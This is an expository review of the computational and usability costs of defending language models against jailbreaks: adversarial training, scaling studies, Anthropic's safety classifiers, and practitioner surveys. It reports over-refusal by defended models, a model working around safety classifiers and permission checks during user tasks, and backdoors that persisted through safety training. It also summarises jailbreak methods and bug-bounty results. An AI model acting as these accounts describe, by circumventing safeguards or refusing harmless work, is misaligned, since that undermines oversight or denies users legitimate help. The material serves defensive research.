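MixAT takes about as long to train as CAT. Adding GCG to MixAT halves the number of harmful requests on which attacks succeed, from six of the 40 to three, but it takes eight times the computation and makes the model refuse more harmless requests. *MixAT* concludes that adding GCG is not worth the extra computation.

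### Refusing too much

Training with R2D2 left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model refused 70% of ordinary harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that it refuses mainly when a message has the formatting that marks it as part of a chat, which tests such as MMLU usually leave out. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the problem.

Another problem was that the harmful examples in the training data were mostly blunt commands, so the R2D2 model learned to refuse blunt commands rather than to recognise harm. This made it less useful, because it refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", though it answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also answered harmful requests phrased politely.

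Later methods reduce the loss of usefulness but do not remove it, and its size depends on the model. On Llama3-8B, MixAT cut the share of harmless requests answered, among those that resemble harmful ones, from 98% to 40%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 73.3 to 55.6, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments with CAPO, larger perturbation budgets generally made the model more robust but less capable, and the most robust settings left it useless.

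Another weakness is that most methods train the model to give a stock refusal, which mainly affects the first few words of its answer. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way begin its answer with a few compliant words. The model then often complied or produced broken text. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does.

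In the method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, the model answers an attacked prompt while a frozen copy of it is given the original request. At every token, training moves the model towards what the copy would have written, even when the answer has started badly. They report fewer successful attacks than with the previous best method and little loss on multiple-choice tests, but the model still refuses too many harmless requests. The method also adds work to training, because the model must write full answers, a judge must rate them and the copy must score every token.

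### Robustness and model size in text classifiers

The experiments so far each used one model size, or a few. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how the computation for attack and defence changes with model size. They turned ten Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Pythia suits comparisons between sizes because its makers pretrained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. They also ran some experiments on the newer Qwen2.5 models.

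Each classifier learned one of six tasks from 20,000 examples:

- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless: choose the more helpful, or the more harmless, of two conversations with an assistant.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two passwords are the same.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

Three attacks added tokens to the text. RandomToken tried random strings, GCG used gradients to choose the tokens, and BEAST built a string token by token without gradients. Success is easy to measure in classification, because an attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

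Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which kept the computation roughly similar across model sizes. They increased the attack from 8 to 64 GCG iterations during training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

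Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become equally robust, but they needed more computation overall because each example takes more to process. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose, unlike in the image classifiers and chat models, possibly because the attack only adds tokens at the end, which a classifier can learn to ignore without losing useful evidence.

This would also fit the results for other attacks. Training with GCG attacks protected models of every size from BEAST, which also adds tokens at the end. When the attacker inserted the adversarial string nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones often kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the start, so a spammer could get around the training by moving the string there.

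### Attacker against defender

Howe and colleagues then examined how the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time on Spam changes as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so if both sides double their computation, the attacker gains more than the defender. For example, at a slope of 0.5, a defender who doubles the training forces the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much computation.

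The slope describes changes, however, and the starting levels favour the defender. Before adversarial training, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining computation succeeded half the time on Spam. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training took ten times as much computation as one attack on one email. The defender does this computation once for each training run, while the attacker has to repeat the attack for every email unless the same string works on many of them.

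Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. They note that training on altered embeddings would be more efficient than training with GCG and might change the slopes.

### How the defender's computation grows

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reanalysed the published data from these experiments. Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes. The main analysis covers eight sizes of Pythia model on Spam, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size. It measures the total computation the defence needs, including the search for attacks, to reduce the success rate of GCG with 128 iterations to 10% or less. Accuracy on clean text had to stay within two points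 of its starting value.

The computation $B$ grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$B(N)\propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. For a model ten times larger, this gives

$$\frac{B(10N)}{B(N)}=10^{0.60}\approx 4.0.$$

The larger model needs about four times as much computation for the defence (2.6 to 6.0 times at the ends of the interval). The number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so the larger model needs 38% as many, but each takes about ten times as much computation, and $0.38\times10$ is about 3.8.

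Pretraining the larger model on the same text takes ten times the computation, so defence becomes a smaller part of the total. Defence took about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining at the smallest model size and 0.03% at the largest. The other tasks gave lower exponents.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence computation for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
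| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

Canale's result is consistent with the advantage that Howe and colleagues found for attackers. Howe and colleagues compared attackers and defenders at a fixed model size. Canale varied the model size and fixed the number of attack iterations, each of which takes the attacker about ten times as much computation against a model ten times larger.

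RandomToken's random strings take far less computation to produce than GCG's attacks, but in these experiments no model trained on them reached the target against GCG, whatever its size or amount of training. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. The exponent of 0.60 therefore applies to one way of training and could be quite different for another.

The original training setup may also have made the exponent too low. Small models went through more rounds, and the attack used on them grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated the small models' computation. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, but they alone give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the setup lowered the exponent. The exponent also appeared to rise with model size, but this trend was not statistically significant.

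The data cannot show what adversarial training would take for a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). The largest model in the analysis had 2.6 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would be almost 400 times larger. The classifiers chose between two labels, whereas a chat model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. Training and testing both used the same attack, GCG, and the target set no limit on refusals of harmless requests, the main side effect in chat models. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

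The work needed to remove a backdoor can depend heavily on what the defender knows. In a second study, Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen models of five sizes. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. When the defender didn't know it, safety training failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes.

### Robustness measured by the attacker's computation

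*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. A success rate alone does not show how hard an attack was. The table gives the average computation per request in trillions of arithmetic operations. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 with additional reinforcement learning for safety.

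| Model | GCG | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 SafeRL, 4 billion | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG needs 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. But an attacker can instead use templates, which wrap the request in standard text and need no search, and these need only 2.8 times as much. The models had ordinary safety training, so the figures do not carry over directly to the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained. They suggest, however, that results for GCG alone can make larger models look better protected than they are.

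The amounts are also small in absolute terms. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need four seconds for the largest amount in the table. In practice, the GCG runs took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. An attacker can also avoid searching on a large model by searching on another model and reusing the strings found there. Such strings succeeded on 15% of requests against a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

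Additional safety training did not help against every attack. With SafeRL, the rewriting attack took more resources and its success rate within ten attempts fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested the versions of the model Tulu 3 that its developers released after each training stage. The version after the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, was the most robust of the trained versions. GCG's success rate never reached 50% against it but did against both later versions. A developer who makes a model robust early in training would therefore need to test it again at the end.

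### What developers disclose

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training "an industry-standard approach" and write that models usually undergo it before public release. They name no developer or model in support, so this is the opinion of informed researchers, not a disclosure by the companies. None of the studies discussed here documents a developer that ran attacks such as GCG as part of training a commercial chat model, or one that declined to do so because of the computation required.

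Research models are easier to check. The code and trained models for *MixAT* are public, so a developer could measure the over-refusal before deciding whether to use the method. Qwen3 SafeRL is also public, and its developers say they used reinforcement learning to make it safer, but such training does not necessarily include an attack that adapts to the model as it learns.

Developers who report "adversarial training" may mean either training against attacks that are updated as the model changes or fine-tuning the model to refuse jailbreaks collected once. The second takes little more computation than any other fine-tuning, and Xhonneux and colleagues treat it as a separate approach because the attacks do not adapt to the model. Outsiders can estimate the computation only if the developer states which attacks it used and how often it updated them.

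## Safety classifiers in deployed language models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published costs and refusal rates for a defence it uses in its products. Separate classifiers read each conversation and stop it if it turns to a forbidden subject, such as making chemical weapons, so the defence does not rely only on the main model to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version.

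### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of school chemistry and household products. Anthropic turns the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every subject in the rules, with harmful and harmless answers.
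2. Another model removes examples in which the first one refused by mistake.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and add known jailbreak techniques. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of those techniques.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune a language model to tell the two kinds apart.

The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users don't have to wait for a check of the whole text, but some harmful text can appear before the stop, as happened in 117 of 10,000 simulated attacks.

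Retraining a separate classifier one-tenth the size of the main model takes about a tenth of the computation with the same examples. Using a classifier probably saves even more work in testing, because retraining it changes only which conversations the system stops, while retraining the main model can change any of its answers. R2D2, for example, made a chat model refuse most harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

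### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all of their reports combined.

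However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. For the next version, the researchers wrote many more rules about harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested this version on 5,681 simulated attacks of kinds left out of the training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Instructing a general-purpose model to act as the classifier took more computation and caused more refusals than using the trained classifiers.

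The thousands of hours of attacks thus tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues also replayed some of the participants' prompts against an improved version of the prototype, trained on the same weapons subjects. It stopped more of them than the prototype had and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but the participants had not designed those prompts to defeat it.

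Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, which was 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. If the main model costs \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens, and the classifiers cost \$0.80 per million tokens they read, then each exchange costs 6.7 cents for the main model and 1.6 cents for the classifiers, an increase of 24%. Almost all of the extra cost comes from reading the long input a second time.

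### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that got past the separate input and output classifiers. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. This took 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation.

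If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of exchanges goes on to the expensive check, the average cost is

$$c_1+q\,c_2.$$

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks. A first check runs on every exchange and uses 1 unit of compute each time. A second check uses 100 units and runs only on the exchanges the first one flags. The first check flags 98 of the attacks and 5% of the harmless exchanges, about 50,000. The second check then stops 93 of the 98 attacks and wrongly stops 1% of the flagged harmless exchanges, about 500. Together the two checks use about 6 million units a day, while running the second check on every exchange would use 100 million.

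The first check uses little computation and can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage only means running the second, more computationally demanding classifier. But it must miss few attacks, because the second classifier runs only on exchanges that the first check flags. In this example, the system wrongly refuses only 0.05% of harmless exchanges, but attacks are so rare that more than five out of six refusals still affect innocent users.

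In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much computation per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore takes $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times the computation of running the second classifier on all traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of a little under two.

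Cunningham and colleagues' final system replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier like the simple spam filter, but takes as its inputs numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The first check then adds almost no computation, so the total added depends mainly on the 5.5% of exchanges that go on to the second stage. This fraction, 0.055, is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving they report. A probe works only with the model whose internal numbers it learned from, so the developer has to fit a new one for each main model.

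The table compares the four systems. People tried to make each one answer eight target questions. An attack is high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computation for the classifiers | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
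| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds much less computation than the original. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which is consistent with 3.5% of the original 23.7%, or about 0.8%.

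The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate in the table, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system also refuses slightly more ordinary traffic than the two-stage cascade. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises is from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the oldest system in the table, the drop is about a third.

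Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but all of them work at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures for computation or refusals. Other developers have published less. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, in which a fast classifier detects the topic and triggers a check that takes more computation. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead emphasises training the main model. It reports that this model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor and can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. None of the sources here gives the computation required by another developer's classifiers or their false-refusal rate.

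### Spending more computation on each answer

A developer can also have the main model reason for longer about its rules before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) discusses a finding by Zaremba and colleagues that longer reasoning brought the success rates of several text attacks close to zero. But the longest reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks that used altered images against an OpenAI model only from 46% to 39%.

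McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can apply a rule to an altered input only if its training has prepared it for such inputs. They tested this on three versions of a model that answers questions about images. An attacker altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, for example that a ball was a cube. The prompt stated the correct answer and told the model to prefer it to the image. They increased the computation simply by repeating this instruction. The table gives the average number of attack steps needed, at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

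| Adversarial training | No instruction | Instruction once | Instruction five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Only the heavily trained model gained much. Including the instruction doubled its number of steps, and four repetitions added another quarter. With a smaller budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model also gained, from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

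A second test used 200 altered photographs and let the models write up to 500 tokens of reasoning instead of answering at once. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model and from 38% to 44.5% for the untrained one. McDonald and colleagues report that only the first gain was statistically significant, but with 200 photographs the difference between gains of 11 and 6.5 points could easily be chance. Their results are clearer for a larger reasoning model, which thousands of tokens of reasoning helped significantly only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

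McDonald and colleagues also cite a contrary finding by Wu and colleagues (2025), that more reasoning can increase the risk if the attacker can see the reasoning or if the model acts on its own. They reply that modest amounts of extra computation already help, and that lengthening the prompt avoids the problem because the model writes nothing extra. The second reply does not apply to their own tests with long reasoning.

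Reasoning can also cost more than a classifier. At the prices assumed earlier, 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning would add 3 cents, or 45%, to a 6.7-cent exchange. The 2025 classifiers would add 24%, and their successors about 1%. But a developer may want the reasoning because it improves ordinary answers. In the test with photographs, it raised accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points.

### False refusals

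A low average refusal rate can conceal a much higher rate on particular subjects. If classifiers refuse 0.05% of all harmless requests, but every refusal falls on the 1% that concern chemistry or biology, they refuse 5% of the harmless requests on those subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports no lost sales, but the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told the outlet that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one person's account, though he can see directly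 which models his customers choose.

Anthropic has reduced the harm in several ways. When a biology query triggers the safeguards, Fable 5 can switch to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Because the safeguards are separate from the main model, Anthropic could release the update two months after launch without waiting for a new main model.

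In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets the new model help users find software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. A developer can therefore lower the false-refusal rate by allowing more requests, without making the classifier more accurate. Individuals and organisations whose work is still blocked can apply to use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, but applying takes time and somebody has to vet the applicants.

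According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the company chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber capabilities, and Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, another current model. The card's summary gives no rates for either comparison.

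### Narrow coverage and later failures

The classifiers in these tests covered only weapons of mass destruction, so they would not stop a request for help with fraud unless somebody wrote rules for it. Sharma and colleagues say the developer can cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating new training data, as they did when they moved from the prototype to the chemical-weapons version. The developer still has to test the classifiers on each new subject, and in some subjects it is harder to separate what is allowed from what is forbidden. In cybersecurity, for example, the same information about a flaw can help an attacker exploit it or the software's owner fix it.

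People have also kept finding failures. No participant in the 2025 paper's test found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic later reported one from a bug bounty on the first generation. Specialists outside the bounty programme found others that worked against the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. One apparent success in the 2025 test came from an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it, so that software needs testing too. The 2026 system card also describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while carrying out a user's task. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

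Sharma and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed, but argue that partial protection can stop a long project. In their simplified model, each step of making a weapon succeeds 95% of the time with full answers and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best participant got full detail on six of ten questions. If the other four answers had half the detail, the chance of success per step would be $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$. The chance of finishing a ten-step project would then fall from 60% without the classifiers to 7% with them. But the model assumes the steps are independent, while a real person could ask again after a failure. A universal jailbreak would also remove the benefit, because it gets full answers at every step.

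### Why Anthropic accepted the cost

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make such weapons, according to its *System card* (2025). The company's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to such findings. Sharma and colleagues state that they developed the classifiers as part of the company's commitments under that policy and expected them to play a crucial role in meeting the ASL-3 standard.

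Going without the classifiers would also have been expensive. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards were by then robust enough for a general release. Without them, the company would have had to limit its most capable model to vetted customers or accept a risk that it had publicly described as serious. The revenue from a general release could justify even a 24% increase in running costs.

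Anthropic also runs the model on computers it controls or rents, so it can install the classifiers once for all users and update them without asking anyone. Developers who publish their models' weights cannot do this, because anyone who runs a copy can leave the classifiers out.

Falling overhead probably helped more later than at the beginning, since Opus 4 came out under the stricter safeguards before Cunningham and colleagues published the system with lower overhead. But they write that the overhead and refusal rate in the 2025 paper "limited the deployment viability" of that version. This is unusually direct evidence that overhead and refusals held back a secure method, though it comes from researchers who were introducing a replacement. The clearest case is the prototype, which withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused ordinary requests at a rate its own developers called impractically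 high. That rate ruled it out, so they built a version that refused less.

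## What practitioners say stops them

Anthropic has explained why it pays for safety classifiers, but few organisations publish such reasons. Most evidence about these decisions comes from researchers who interview or survey the people who build machine-learning systems. These researchers usually write about "adversarial machine learning", a wider term than secure learning because it covers attacks that copy a model or extract private data from it, as well as evasion and poisoning.

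In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, for an average of 80 minutes each, about why companies lack defences. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence.

### Nobody asks for a defence

The participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, and these requirements almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had taken university courses that dealt with the subject, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. One engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

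Only one participant, a defence contractor, recalled a task that explicitly took such attacks into account. The contractor's team saw them often, but even its clients rarely asked for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

Hardly anyone assessed the risk unless they were required to. One participant tested a model for these weaknesses before release, and nobody monitored a model for attacks afterwards. The others measured accuracy or tried odd inputs by hand, and one offered colleagues a treat for breaking the model. Testing by hand can find inputs the designers overlooked, but it will probably miss those an attacker has optimised.

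Some participants also misjudged what an attacker needs. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to manipulate the inputs. The answers to queries can be enough for such an attack. Because the risk seemed not to exist, this participant could not have weighed it against the cost of a defence.

Responsibility was equally unclear. Data scientists often did not know how their colleagues had collected the data, and one data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. Poisoning attacks exploit this gap because they enter with the data and do their damage after the model is in use. When the interviewers asked who should protect the model, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company, and only one reported a team with that job.

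### Time, specialists and lost accuracy

Participants cited time and money when the interviewers asked what would stand in the way of a defence. Several worked to short deadlines, and one said there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The defence contractor thought a company would need three or four very expensive specialists and have to spend millions of dollars a year.

Practitioners disagreed about whether customers would accept lower accuracy in exchange for security. One thought they would if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Another said a bank would not, because its errors cost money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead. Both could be right, since the loss ranges from about one percentage point to tens of points, depending on the method and the task.

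Many participants said they would look for a ready-made defence, such as a Python package or a function in their cloud service, but none knew of one. They also had trouble with research papers. The defence contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them, and another participant said that reproducing published results was never straightforward.

Of the three barriers in the technical literature, difficulty of implementation therefore has the most support. But practitioners describe a broader problem than researchers usually do. Before anyone can tune the settings of single-step adversarial training, somebody has to know that the method exists, have time to try it and be responsible for the result.

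Participants raised theoretical requirements only indirectly, by complaining that papers assume too much background and rarely explain how to use the method in practice. Mink and colleagues report no objections to convex losses or unique equilibria, but people are unlikely to object to such requirements in methods they have never studied.

The study's main findings do not include the computation needed for training. This is only weak evidence that computation does not matter, because people who have never tried a defence cannot say how long it takes to train. They would discover how much computation it needs only after they had learned of the attack, judged it a real risk and found a method.

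Adversarial training multiplies training time, but many practitioners might still find the cost small because their training time is often short to begin with. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI. Just over half had data with between 10 and 1,000 features per example, and large photographs like those in ImageNet were not among the common kinds of data. Extra work at prediction time could be more of a problem, since 36% needed results in real time and only 11% said that speed did not matter at all. A company that needs real-time results would have trouble with a defence that runs a model thousands of times per answer.

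### Whom the interviews missed

Mink and colleagues recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. Their advertisement did not mention security, which avoided attracting people with a special interest in it. But freelancers may know little about the security staff of the companies they work for and may be absent when those companies decide what to protect.

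Few participants faced active attackers. Their projects included forecasting sales, estimating property values, recommending products and transcribing calls. The study lists no spam filters, malware detectors or content filters, the applications for which researchers designed most of the defences in earlier sections. A team that forecasts demand for a postal service has good reason not to train against evasion, regardless of cost.

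Mink and colleagues wanted to discover which barriers exist, not to measure how common each one is, so "nearly half" is not an estimate for the whole industry.

Their participants' answers about cost were also mostly guesses. The interviewers explained adversarial machine learning to everyone before asking about obstacles, so some people were estimating the cost of something they had first heard of minutes earlier. That is different from a team testing a defence, measuring the extra cost and rejecting it.

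### Other interviews and surveys

An earlier study did include organisations that face real attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity companies as well as banks, healthcare organisations and government bodies. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Five of the 28 had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, who worried more about phishing and ordinary malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

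Some of this has since changed. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft asked for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that the research organisation MITRE keeps for ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE now maintains one, called ATLAS. Some large AI developers also run their own defences, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

Ten of the organisations in their study bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. This finding may matter more now than it did in 2020. A company that builds a product on Claude gets these classifiers without choosing them. The provider makes the decision about cost, so interviews with the customer's engineers would reveal little about it. Later research largely leaves out such customers. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they only used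 tools like ChatGPT.

Lack of education does not fully explain the low awareness. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and the threats those systems faced. Nine of the 14 who described their background had doctorates, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. Even so, they often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, for example by starting a sentence about evasion and ending it with cryptographic keys.

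The practitioners also thought about the security of a whole workflow, whereas researchers usually study one model by itself. That view may have been more realistic, since an attacker has to get past the rest of the system too.

Bieringer and colleagues first approached two large multinational companies, and both refused after internal risk assessments. If other large companies do the same, the companies with the most experience defending models may be missing from the published interviews.

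*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that organisations had more defences in place if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Respondents who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because their application, or the way they ran it, made the attack infeasible. This suggests that at least some organisations adjust their defences to the danger they see. Cost may still decide which defence they choose, but the survey's main findings do not cover this.

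The sample probably overstates awareness. The researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for a toolkit of attacks and defences, and some people declined to take part because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant. Even in this group, only 29% reported knowing about adversarial machine learning. The same two researchers led the 2022 and 2023 surveys and the start-up interviews, so these studies are not fully independent.

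More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. About two-thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy most, while two chose the time the model takes and two its overall performance. The answers about time come closest to a complaint about computation, but the study does not separate training from prediction. Among non-technical factors, the participants rated ethics highest and money lowest. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes practitioners' awareness as low but relies on older studies, so it is unclear whether awareness has risen since the 2023 interviews.

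### Attackers who blur a logo

People may not have considered a defence because they know too little about it, but they might not want one even if they knew more. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that security teams give these defences a low priority because actual attackers succeed with simpler methods. Four of the six researchers worked in industry, including one at Meta.

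They describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of checks. It looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and only then at the content of a post. A spammer has to get past all four and usually cannot tell which one blocked the post. Making the content classifier robust would strengthen only the last layer.

They also looked for sophisticated attacks in the records of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed these pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifier, which took 4,600 pages. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping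 the image (20). An attacker can do all of these without computing a gradient, and training a classifier against small pixel changes does not cover them.

However, the sample contains only pages that the system could not classify confidently. If an attacker had made a page that the system confidently classified as harmless, no analyst would have received it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker used gradients.

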